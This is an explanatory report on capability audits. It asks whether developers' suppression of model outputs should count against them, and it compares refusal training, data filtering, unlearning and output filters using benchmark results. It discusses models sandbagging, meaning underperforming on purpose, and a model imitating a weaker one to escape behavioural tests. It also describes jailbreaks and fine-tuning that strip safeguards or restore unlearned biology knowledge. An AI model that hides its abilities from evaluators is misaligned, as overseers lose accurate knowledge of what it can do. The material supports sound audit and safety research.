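# Should suppressing model outputs count against developers in capability audits?

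## What a capability audit measures and how developers suppress outputs

In a capability audit, someone outside the company that developed an AI model tests what the model can do. Auditors concentrate on dangerous areas, such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous action. Developers run similar tests in-house, and several, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks that tie the results to release decisions. To keep their models from producing dangerous material, developers may also leave it out of the training data, train the model to decline certain requests, or place a filter between the model and the user. "Suppression" here means any measure that stops a model from showing knowledge or skill, whether or not the model still has it.

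Suppressing a model's outputs can make the results of a capability audit hard to interpret. Suppose an outside evaluator tests a model on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model scores 27 percent, while random guessing among the four options would score about 25 percent. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and be withholding it. The score fits both explanations, which call for very different precautions. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, lists it as good practice to confirm that a low score reflects limited ability rather than refusal or deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging"). This is sensible advice, but an evaluator who sees only the model's answers may be unable to follow it.

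### Two questions under one name

An audit can measure what a model could do without safeguards, or it can test whether the safeguards hold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes a separate type of test for each. A "maximal capability evaluation" tests the model at its most capable, usually after the developer has trained it to follow instructions and before adding guardrails. Testers may use any method available to a given attacker, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. The developer can then use the result to determine which safeguards the model needs. A "safeguard evaluation" tests the model with guardrails in place, mostly using cleverly written prompts, and must be repeated whenever the model, its tools or its protections change.

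An auditor testing safeguards counts a model's refusal to help with a pathogen as a finding, but the same refusal obstructs an auditor testing capability because it leaves open what the model would have answered. The 27 percent could therefore be good evidence that a safeguard works but almost no evidence about what the model knows.

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sets out how to evaluate safeguards separately from capability. The developer first states a requirement, for instance that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyber attacks with the model, and names the attackers it has in mind. It then lists its safeguards, collects evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether all of this is enough. The principles say little about capability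 and leave out the security measures that stop someone from stealing the model, so a developer could satisfy every step without telling the auditor what capabilities a thief would gain.

Test results support keeping the questions separate. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology and scored three things separately: hazardous knowledge, resistance to a persistent attacker over many turns, and how usable the dangerous content was once a model complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the models that resisted best did not produce less usable content when they gave in. The knowledge score came from questioning the public service, so it reflects only what each model disclosed, and a model may know more than that.

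### Why the capability behind the safeguards matters

A model's underlying capability matters in practice because the guard can fail in several ways. Developers could fairly object that auditors should judge the guarded system, since it is the only one users encounter, and they would be right if the guard were permanent.

Attackers can get round safeguards. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts, even though defences had improved over the year. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards across many requests) against the best-defended systems.

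A model's weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model, can also leave the developer's control, either through a leak or through a deliberate open-weight release. Anyone with a copy can then run the model without the developer's filters and train it further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can at most make the work onerous. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. It concludes that open-weight developers should set the capability levels that trigger precautions more conservatively.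 Z.AI's co-authorship matters because the company develops open-weight models and the rule applies to its own releases.

Open models are also capable enough for the point to matter. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open models matched the performance of closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. For a model behind a well-secured interface, the capability question matters mainly in case the model is stolen or jailbroken, but for an open-weight model it is almost the only question.

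### Four kinds of suppression

Developers can intervene at four points in a model's life, and the point they choose largely settles what an auditor could still find.

Data filtering comes earliest. The developer removes hazardous material from the data before training, so the model never learns it. If the filter works, the model in the example scores 27 percent because it really is guessing. No earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) will do better, because no earlier copy knew more. A version with the missing knowledge would exist only if the developer had also trained a twin on unfiltered data, and a developer has little reason to pay for one outside research. However, Casper and colleagues report that while filtering has sharply reduced knowledge of topics related to biological risk in some experiments, one implementation had no useful effect on OpenAI's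 open-weight model gpt-oss. Researchers also disagree about how well a filtered model withstands an attacker who trains the missing knowledge back in. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) attributes a leading positive result to the way the experimenters parameterised their model. A developer's statement that it filtered the data is therefore a reason to believe a low score, but not proof of it.

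In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further to remove knowledge it already has. One widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal representations of the target field towards a random vector while holding its representations of other material steady. To an evaluator, the result can look just like successful filtering, because the model still answers questions but does no better than guessing. Unlike with filtering, however, much of the knowledge can survive in the weights in a form the model no longer uses, and a little more training can bring it back, an effect called relearning. The model as it stood just before unlearning also provides a pre-suppression checkpoint, though the developer may not keep it.

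These two methods are becoming harder to separate. *DETER* (2026) describes filtering the documents and also suppressing a model's capability in a field during pretraining, the first phase, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. This is meant to make the model tamper-resistant, so that an attacker can't easily recover the capability by fine-tuning the model on that field. A developer who uses this approach may have no copy of the model from before the suppression, and an auditor should not treat the lack of one as a sign of concealment.

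Refusal training leaves more of the model's capability intact than other suppression methods do. The developer teaches the model to decline certain requests, usually after pretraining, which mainly changes how it responds to those requests. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on data filtering with colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, says the unsafe knowledge remains in the weights, where anyone able to fine-tune an open model can reach it. The model may also decline benchmark questions, and a grader who counts every missing answer as wrong will mistake appropriate refusals for ignorance.

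Developers also have checkpoints from before refusal training, but a model fresh from pretraining may do badly simply because it has not learned to follow instructions. A better model to test is a helpful-only one, which is trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse harmful ones. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers keep such "low-refusal" versions for assessment, sometimes with extra training in the field of concern, because ordinary safety-trained models mask capabilities that even attackers with few resources could reach. The Forum is the developers' own industry body, so a developer cannot easily argue that the safety-trained model is a fair test of capability.

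Output filters leave the model's weights unchanged. A separate system reads the request or the answer and blocks, replaces or reroutes it. The developer can therefore show the unfiltered model by switching the filter off, without needing an earlier checkpoint. With open weights, users can switch the filter off themselves, which Casper and colleagues call trivial. From outside, though, a filter is easy to mistake for a property of the model. Jin and colleagues measured how often services silently dropped queries before any visible refusal, and the rate reached 78.6 percent at the most heavily filtered service. Separating these drops from the models' own refusals changed how the models ranked on expected harm. A company could change its drop rate overnight without retraining a model.

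### What the auditor can see

How well an auditor can tell these cases apart depends on access. The standard terms come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights, its activations (the internal signals it produces as it works) and the ability to fine-tune it. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the results of internal tests.

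"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" reported in January 2024 that publicly known outside audits of leading commercial systems had relied on black-box access, supplemented by little more than summary documents. The paper argues that black-box auditors cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, and that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave on untested inputs. Auditors who can fine-tune the model, however, can search for dormant abilities that the developer has tried to train away. To address the worry that auditors might leak a valuable model, the paper proposes "de facto white-box" access, which lets them run whatever analysis they like on the developer's own servers without being able to copy the weights.

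*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators still often had only black-box access, and sometimes had a week or less to test a model before release. It warns of false negatives, in which an audit misses a dangerous capability that exists. The paper's scheme, condensed into access levels AL1 to AL3, counts querying a helpful-only model, or a model with its filters off, as black-box access, because the auditor still sees only inputs and outputs. The depth of access is therefore separate from the version of the model being tested. An auditor with black-box access to a helpful-only model has already got past refusal training and filters, but unlearning would still mislead that auditor.

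Even with the right version of the model, the auditor has to get it to do its best. This is called elicitation, and it involves prompting, tools, fine-tuning and persistence. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, shows how much persistence alone can matter. AISI varied the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) that an AI agent could use on each task. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks in its suite of narrow cyber problems only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. In one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million. When the score is still rising at the end of a test, AISI treats it as a lower bound. On a healthcare benchmark, however, every model levelled off within its usual budget, so a flat curve gives the auditor some evidence that more tokens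 would not raise the score.

None of those shortfalls involved suppression. Even when the developer has hidden nothing, testing with prompts alone gives only a lower bound on capability. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a capable model may still fail because of the prompt, the tools or the budget. Suppression adds another reason for failure that more effort of the same kind may not remove.

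*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives this asymmetry a mathematical form by representing the model and its evaluator each by the pairs of inputs it can tell apart. If the model misses a difference that the evaluator can see, it must respond to both inputs in the same way, and an evaluator who tries both will catch it. If the model sees every difference that the evaluator sees and others too, it can answer as if it did not see the extra ones. Similarly, a musician can pretend not to hear a difference between two notes, but someone who cannot hear it cannot pretend to over enough trials. Passing a test therefore puts a lower bound on what the model can distinguish, but no upper bound, so no behavioural test, however extensive, can expose a model that exactly imitates a weaker one.

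The theorem is narrower than it may sound, because it concerns only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a skill but not sufficient. Concealment in practice is also often imperfect, and Mahran discusses published cases in which further elicitation, or random noise added to the weights, revealed a hidden ability. But the theorem does mean that an auditor cannot conclude from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability without also assuming that the model is cooperating. The Frontier Model Forum says maximal capability evaluations find an "upper bound", which is a fair description of the aim, but the result is still the best performance anyone managed to get. To say with confidence that a capability is absent, an auditor needs other evidence, such as records of what went into the training data and how much the filter missed.

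### What "count against" can mean

Whether suppression should count against a developer depends heavily on what "counting against" involves. Counting against a developer could take at least three forms, which need different amounts of justification.

The mildest option is to treat the score as a minimum. The auditor reports that the model that scored 27 percent performs at least this well under the test conditions, but does not certify that it lacks the knowledge. This accuses nobody of wrongdoing. It follows from how testing works and would apply even if the developer had suppressed nothing, though suppression widens the range of abilities consistent with the score. The developer loses a favourable conclusion that the evidence never supported.

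An auditor can go further and assume that the capability is present. The model then gets the precautions meant for one that has shown the dangerous capability. A lower bound cannot justify this assumption, because it only leaves open the possibility that the capability is present. The auditor needs some positive reason, perhaps that similar models have the capability, or that the developer is withholding a helpful-only version that would settle the question. The assumption is weakest when the developer filtered the training data. A developer who filtered well has no stronger version to produce, so a rule that presumed capability when a developer could not produce one would most penalize the one method that can keep a model from learning the material at all.

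Penalising a developer, for example with a fine or a blocked release, means judging its conduct rather than estimating what the model can do. It presupposes that the developer broke a duty. Suppression alone is a weak basis for that claim, because some developers' safety frameworks require safeguards once a model passes a capability threshold, and a penalty would then punish a company for doing what it had promised. This objection does not apply to hiding the suppression from the auditor, or to destroying the checkpoint that would have shown what the model could do before.

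## What a refusing model still knows

In March 2025, researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety group, tried to find out what knowledge refusals concealed in four commercial models, using only the access an ordinary customer has. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports their tests of OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have superseded all four, so the scores are now useful mainly as a demonstration of the method.

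### Four models, two measurements

The researchers had no helpful-only versions to test, so they measured knowledge and willingness separately, with two sets of questions from the same source. For knowledge, they used WMDP-Chem, the roughly 400 chemistry questions in WMDP. Each question is harmless enough that the models almost never refused it. For willingness, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests a poisoner might type. They kept the 39 that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled unsafe. An automated grader then judged whether each model had complied.

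| Model | WMDP-Chem accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

To show how the results might inform a release decision, the team set thresholds of 60 percent accuracy and 20 percent compliance. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), the team's later summary, calls these thresholds arbitrary. GPT-4o exceeded both, which suggested that OpenAI should strengthen its safeguards before deploying the model at all. o1 exceeded only the accuracy threshold, so OpenAI could reasonably offer it through an interface, provided the company kept the weights secure and prevented malicious fine-tuning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were below both thresholds, and the team thought they might be safe even with their weights published.

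Someone who saw only the accuracy scores would have treated o1 and GPT-4o alike, although GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests more than three times as often. Judging by compliance rates alone would have put o1 level with Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though o1 is much better at chemistry and so would be more useful to someone who stole it. Under a laxer accuracy threshold of 80 percent, which the team also tried, all four models pass on capability. An auditor who checked only capability would then miss that GPT-4o's safeguards are weak, which would matter more in a stronger successor.

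The verdict on Claude and Gemini is the weakest part of the case study. Bowen and colleagues describe their accuracy scores as lower bounds on what the unguarded models could do. O1's score of 70 percent therefore puts it above a 60 percent line, but Gemini's 45 percent doesn't show that Gemini is below it. The compliance rates also come from only 39 requests, so a rate of 10 to 15 percent means a model complied with about four to six. Those counts are too small to rank the three more cautious models against each other, though GPT-4o complied with about 20 requests, which is clearly more.

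The method assumes that a model's score on the harmless questions would stay the same if it stopped refusing the dangerous ones. The team could check this for Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models by training a copy of each to comply and testing both versions, but nobody outside the companies could do so for the four closed models.

| Llama 3 model (parameters) | WMDP-Chem accuracy, original → compliant copy | Refusal of dangerous requests, original → compliant copy |
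|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 1 billion | 22% → 23% | 74% → 8% |
| 3.2, 3 billion | 28% → 29% | 84% → 3% |
| 3.1, 8 billion | 54% → 52% | 80% → 8% |
| 3.1, 70 billion | 64% → 64% | 46% → 8% |
| 3.3, 70 billion | 66% → 66% | 64% → 21% |

Refusals fell sharply, but accuracy hardly changed. The smallest model refused 74 percent of the dangerous requests, but its accuracy was no better than guessing, so its refusals hid little knowledge. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, refused slightly less often and knew far more. An auditor can therefore learn almost nothing about how much a model knows from its refusal rate alone.

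### How to score a refusal

When a model refuses some questions on a knowledge test, the grader has to decide how to score the refusals. The case study avoided this common difficulty because the model refused so few of its knowledge questions.

In a hypothetical example, a model would get 70 of 100 four-option questions right if it answered them all, but it refuses 40 of them at random. On average, it would have got 28 of those 40 right, so it gets 42 of the remaining 60 right. If the grader counts refusals as wrong, the model scores 42 out of 100. If the grader treats each refusal as a guess, worth a quarter of a mark, the model gains 10 marks and scores 52. If the grader leaves the refusals out, the model scores 42 out of 60, or 70 percent, which is its true accuracy on the full set.

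Leaving refusals out gives the correct figure only because the model refused at random. If it had refused only questions it could answer, it would have scored 30 out of 60, or 50 percent. If it had refused all 30 questions it would have got wrong, plus 10 others, it would have scored 100 percent. An auditor who sees 42 right answers, 18 wrong ones and 40 refusals can be certain only that the model would have scored between 42 and 82 percent if it had answered every question.

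Real refusals depend on what the model is asked to assess. *BioFirewall* (2026), which proposes a way to screen the genetic sequences that AI agents design, includes a test in which models were asked to assess 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences. Error rates for these two models cover only the sequences they agreed to assess, which include a smaller share of toxin stand-ins than the full set.

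Developers do not always score refusals the same way, even within a single report. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 other open models. On World-Class Biology, a set of 96 difficult free-form questions, Beam scored 37.9 percent with refusals counted as wrong and 39.8 percent with refusals left out, which moved it from eighth place to sixth. The choice made little difference to the score because Beam refused only 4.9 percent of the questions. On three multiple-choice biology tests, the company counted any answer that did not match the key as wrong and did not track refusals. It warns that leaving refusals out may mean comparing models on different questions, and sensibly recommends reading that score alongside the raw score and the refusal rate.

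In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20 percent. The released model scored zero, but only because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a version to comply and to do better at biology, and that version beat the experts. Some of the gain came from new skill, so the final score overstates what the refusals had concealed.

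On multiple-choice tests, an auditor with grey-box access can often get around refusals. The auditor counts the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, even if a refusal is more likely than any of the letters. FAR.AI used this technique in its next project, which measured how much difference safeguards make at different model sizes.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capability" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They measured this capability by multiplying a model's accuracy on WMDP by the share of dangerous requests it complied with, so a model that knows a lot but always refuses scores zero. Ideally, they would have used realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such benchmark, and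 publishing one would itself be hazardous.

In the main experiment, the team tested five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, first as Meta released them and again after removing their safeguards. The team measured accuracy on the biology part of WMDP and compliance on 283 questions about biological weapons, written by a language model and screened by Llama Guard.

Accuracy rose from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest, and removing the safeguards did not significantly change it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous requests, while the models without safeguards complied with up to 95 percent. The 70-billion-parameter model, however, complied fairly often even with its safeguards in place.

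The gap grew with size because the larger models had more knowledge to release. If every altered model complied 95 percent of the time, effective dangerous capability would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. For most of the original models, it was below 0.05. An auditor who tested only the originals would have seen little difference in danger between most of them, although the largest was much more dangerous once its safeguards were removed. The team found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

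The growth of the gap is more informative than its size, because a model that guessed at every WMDP question and complied 95 percent of the time would score about 0.24 with no relevant knowledge. The measure also assumes that a model is equally accurate on dangerous and harmless questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it will overstate the danger if that is false. They studied only two model families, and neither had safeguards designed to survive tampering.

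Removing safeguards can also damage a model in ways that multiple-choice tests miss. After the team fine-tuned models to comply, a grader rated their answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses in larger models. Their WMDP scores barely showed the damage. A second method of removing safeguards barely changed the quality of the answers, so an auditor can't count on the damage to limit what an attacker could get.

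### Measurements on newer models

Knowledge and refusal are still separate in the models of 2026. Reflection AI tested Beam and 12 other open models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, 100 questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. All 13 scored between 48.3 and 61 percent, well above the 31 percent reference score for human experts. The company also gave them 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1 percent, Beam 64.6 percent and gpt-oss-120b 61.3 percent. No other model refused more than 35.9 percent.

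Beam scored 61 percent on the pathogen test and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 60 percent, but Beam refused high-risk requests at nearly twice Kimi's rate or more. The contrast between o1 and GPT-4o was much the same. Reflection AI was grading its own model, but the tests came from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity nonprofit, and a company has little obvious reason to exaggerate its model's knowledge of pathogens.

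Refusal rates vary even more widely when the comparison includes closed models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) gave the same 141 biology research prompts to 19 frontier models and found strict refusal rates from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. With a range that wide, a grader who counted refusals as wrong answers would mostly be ranking the models by how cautious they were. Of the 18 models checked for partial help, nine hedged and then helped with some of the riskiest prompts, which a simple count of refusals can't detect.

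An independent evaluation found similar behaviour outside biology. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism reported the results in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. The evaluation covered nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. The models refused outright in 57 percent of responses. In another 15 percent, they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the material anyway. Changing the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent. Two versions that third parties had stripped of their safety training complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

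Testers trying to defeat safeguards have found some of them very weak. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98 to 100 percent of the time. Sometimes safeguards hardly interfere with an evaluation. According to CTC Sentinel, Kimi K3 attempted to develop exploits despite its safeguards when the British and American government institutes tested it for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). None of these projects repeated FAR.AI's full comparison of knowledge and compliance before and after removing a model's safeguards, so they do not show whether the gap has kept growing with model size.

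### Are harmless questions enough?

If harmless questions reveal what a model knows, a developer could argue that refusals do little damage to an audit. The auditor could get honest answers from the public model using WMDP or a similar benchmark, and would not need access to the helpful-only version.

For factual knowledge, the argument is largely right. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared one of the company's open-weight models with three others on WMDP. Only gpt-oss-120b refused any questions in biology or chemistry, and it refused 0.6 percent in biology and 1.7 percent in chemistry. Similarly, training the Llama 3 models to comply added almost nothing to their multiple-choice scores.

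In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options from WMDP questions and put each open-ended version repeatedly to two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Both models refused some questions, and Llama refused some of them in most attempts. When the same questions included answer options, the models almost never refused, and they answered the questions they had refused in open-ended form about as accurately as those they had always answered.

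The researchers then examined the models' internal layers, which process a question in sequence. When Llama receives an open-ended question that it will refuse, the refusal signal builds gradually from about layer 11. When it receives a multiple-choice question, it selects a letter between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal signal stays near zero. The instruction to reply with a letter triggers the difference. Disabling the components that select the letter raised the probability of a refusal from under 1 percent to about 5 percent, so letter selection seems to suppress refusals, though it may not be the only cause. The effect was weaker in Qwen.

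The argument still depends on the model answering the harmless questions, and newer models may not. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more than a third of the harmless sequences in the *BioFirewall* test. The developer's safeguards may block a question that its writer considers benign. Harmless questions also don't protect against unlearning, which can lower the multiple-choice score itself.

The argument mostly fails for long practical tasks, because factual knowledge is a poor guide to whether a model can carry out a project. Beam came first of the 13 models on the pathogen test but eleventh on both biology tasks that required many steps with software tools. It refused only once in those two tasks, so refusals do not explain the difference. To assess practical ability, an auditor has to watch the model attempt practical work.

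Refusals lower scores more on long tasks, because a single refusal can end the whole attempt. On a test of 100 separate questions, it loses the model at most one mark. Suppose, hypothetically, that a task has 20 steps and the model has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing at each. It would get through without a refusal only 36 percent of the time, even if it could do every step perfectly.

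Refusals are also harder to recognise in long tasks, because it can be difficult to tell from the transcript alone whether a model is refusing or stuck. When Meta tested gpt-oss-120b on 40 hacking challenges, the model sometimes described a general strategy without carrying it out. Meta calls these possible "soft refusals" and suggests they may help explain why the model solved none of the eight hard challenges. The evidence is weak, because the other three models each solved only one of them. Wallace and colleagues had reported that gpt-oss never refused in OpenAI's own cyber tests, but the two teams may have counted different things as refusals.

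Test designers can make practical questions less alarming too. Meta commissioned questions about laboratory procedures for 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones, and gpt-oss refused only 3 to 4 percent of the questions on Meta's two private biology tests. But the procedure questions were multiple-choice and tested whether a model could spot a missing step, which is easier than planning and completing the work. The long-form questions that gpt-oss refused, and scored zero on, came closer to what an attacker would need.

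A small trial by Reflection AI shows that refusals can make even a realistic test hard to interpret. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, with help from either Kimi K3 or a pre-launch version of Beam. They did no laboratory work. Kimi's users averaged 6.6 points and Beam's averaged 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one person earned about 85 percent of the Kimi group's points. Reflection AI says the result is not statistically significant. Even if a larger trial confirmed the difference, the cause could be that Beam was less capable of helping or that it refused more often. To separate those explanations, the company would also need to run the trial with a helpful-only version of Beam.

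## Unlearned biology knowledge that fine-tuning brought back

Unlike refusal training, unlearning lowers a model's score even on harmless questions. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the knowledge is gone by using eight methods to unlearn biology knowledge from an open model, then trying eleven methods to recover it.

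### Eight ways to unlearn, eleven ways to recover

The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that correctly answers 70 percent of the questions in WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP. For each unlearning method, they trained the model on 1,600 passages from biology papers, which WMDP provides as material to forget, and on up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages to preserve its general ability. They saved eight checkpoints per method, which gave them 64 models, and added a model that the inventors of one method had released publicly.

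RMU is a good example of how unlearning can lower a score without removing much. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it to the next layer. On hazardous text, RMU penalises the squared distance between the model's vector h at a chosen layer and a scaled-up copy of a random vector u, ‖h − c·u‖², where c is the scale. On other text, a second penalty keeps h close to its original value. A question about a pathogen then reaches the later layers as noise, and the model can only guess. Che and colleagues used RMU to change the weights of just three layers, so whatever the other layers had stored about biology was still there.

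Several of the other methods also scramble or redirect the model's internal representations. Gradient Difference trains the model to predict hazardous text badly. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains it to write about the subject as if it knew nothing. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training so the model learns to resist it.

Five of the eleven recovery methods used only prompts. Four of those searched automatically for text that would raise the score on any question, and the fifth used a handwritten prompt. The other six tampered with the model itself. Two altered its internal signals while it ran, one deleted its least important weights, and three fine-tuned it on biology papers or Wikipedia text.

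The table gives the most successful checkpoint for each unlearning method. The recovered share, calculated from the paper's scores, is the score after tampering minus the unlearned score, divided by the original score minus the unlearned score.

| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | After best prompt method | After best tampering method | Recovered share | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
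| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 84% | 0.73 |
| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% | 0.95 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% | 0.09 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 85% | 0.85 |

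Tampering raised the RMU model's score from 26 to 57 percent, recovering 31 of the 44 points it had lost. It raised the ELM model's score to a point above the original. Before the tampering, most of these models had scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

The last column is the paper's own measure of how well each method worked before anyone attacked it:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − chance)

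General ability is an average of two multiple-choice tests, which count for a quarter each, and a test of longer written answers, which counts for half. The original model scores 0, and a score of 1 means the model fell to guessing on WMDP-Bio but kept all its general ability. With RMU, WMDP-Bio accuracy fell by 0.44 and general ability by 0.06, so the score is (0.44 − 0.06) ÷ 0.45, or 0.84.

A high unlearning score does not show whether the knowledge will come back. Representation Rerouting had the best score of the eight methods, yet tampering restored 91 percent of what the model had lost. TAR was the only method that resisted tampering, with 19 percent recovered, but the TAR model could barely write fluent text. Its score for written answers fell from 0.78 to 0.12. A model that damaged may be unable to show what it knows, so the 19 percent figure is weak evidence that TAR removed the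 knowledge.

### How little fine-tuning it took

Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering. Che and colleagues report that it could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps, where a step is one update of the model's weights, though their appendix also lists some runs of 25 to 50 steps. A single step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

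Testing a model by fine-tuning it also takes little compute. The team's most demanding prompt searches ran the model at least 5,120 times each, whereas the fine-tuning took a few dozen steps at most. The prompt searches also usually recovered much less of the knowledge. The best prompt raised the Representation Rerouting model's score only from 26 to 28 percent, so an auditor with black-box access could have worked for weeks and still concluded that the model was guessing.

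### Use in audits of closed models

Users of a closed model usually can't change its weights, but an auditor may still learn something from tampering about what those users could do with prompts. Che and colleagues wanted to know whether tampering could substitute for prompts that nobody has found yet.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt methods on 64 of the 65 models tested. For a harder test, team members at AISI attacked the models with a private prompt-based method that their colleagues had no access to. Fine-tuning matched or beat that method on 60 of the 65 models.

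Fine-tuning on hazardous or related material therefore gives an auditor a cautious upper bound that is often very high. It would put the Representation Rerouting model at 66 percent, although no prompt got it past 28. Gentler tampering was a better guide to which models would give way to prompts. Deleting some weights, or fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, produced gains that correlated with the gains from prompting, including AISI's private method. Adding tampering results to the four predictors in the team's statistical model of each model's worst result under prompting raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

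That is a modest improvement, and it comes from variants of one 8-billion-parameter model. The increase in a model's WMDP-Bio score after tampering also did not predict well how it performed on AISI's own evaluation of biology capability. If the developer of a closed model allows fine-tuning on its own servers, an auditor can still use fine-tuning to judge how much the developer is relying on nobody finding the right prompt.

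### Did fine-tuning teach the knowledge afresh?

All of this assumes that the knowledge was in the model before fine-tuning began, but fine-tuning can also teach a model things it didn't know. If the test itself supplied the missing knowledge, a developer could fail despite having done an honest and thorough job of unlearning.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) make this case in detail in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. (Robert Kirk of AISI worked on both papers, so they do not come from opposing camps.) One experiment used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, was written. The model therefore could not have known anything about these people. After training on questions about some of them, it still scored significantly higher on questions about the others. The questions evidently contained patterns that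 helped the model guess. An auditor who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would have wrongly concluded that the model had retained the knowledge.

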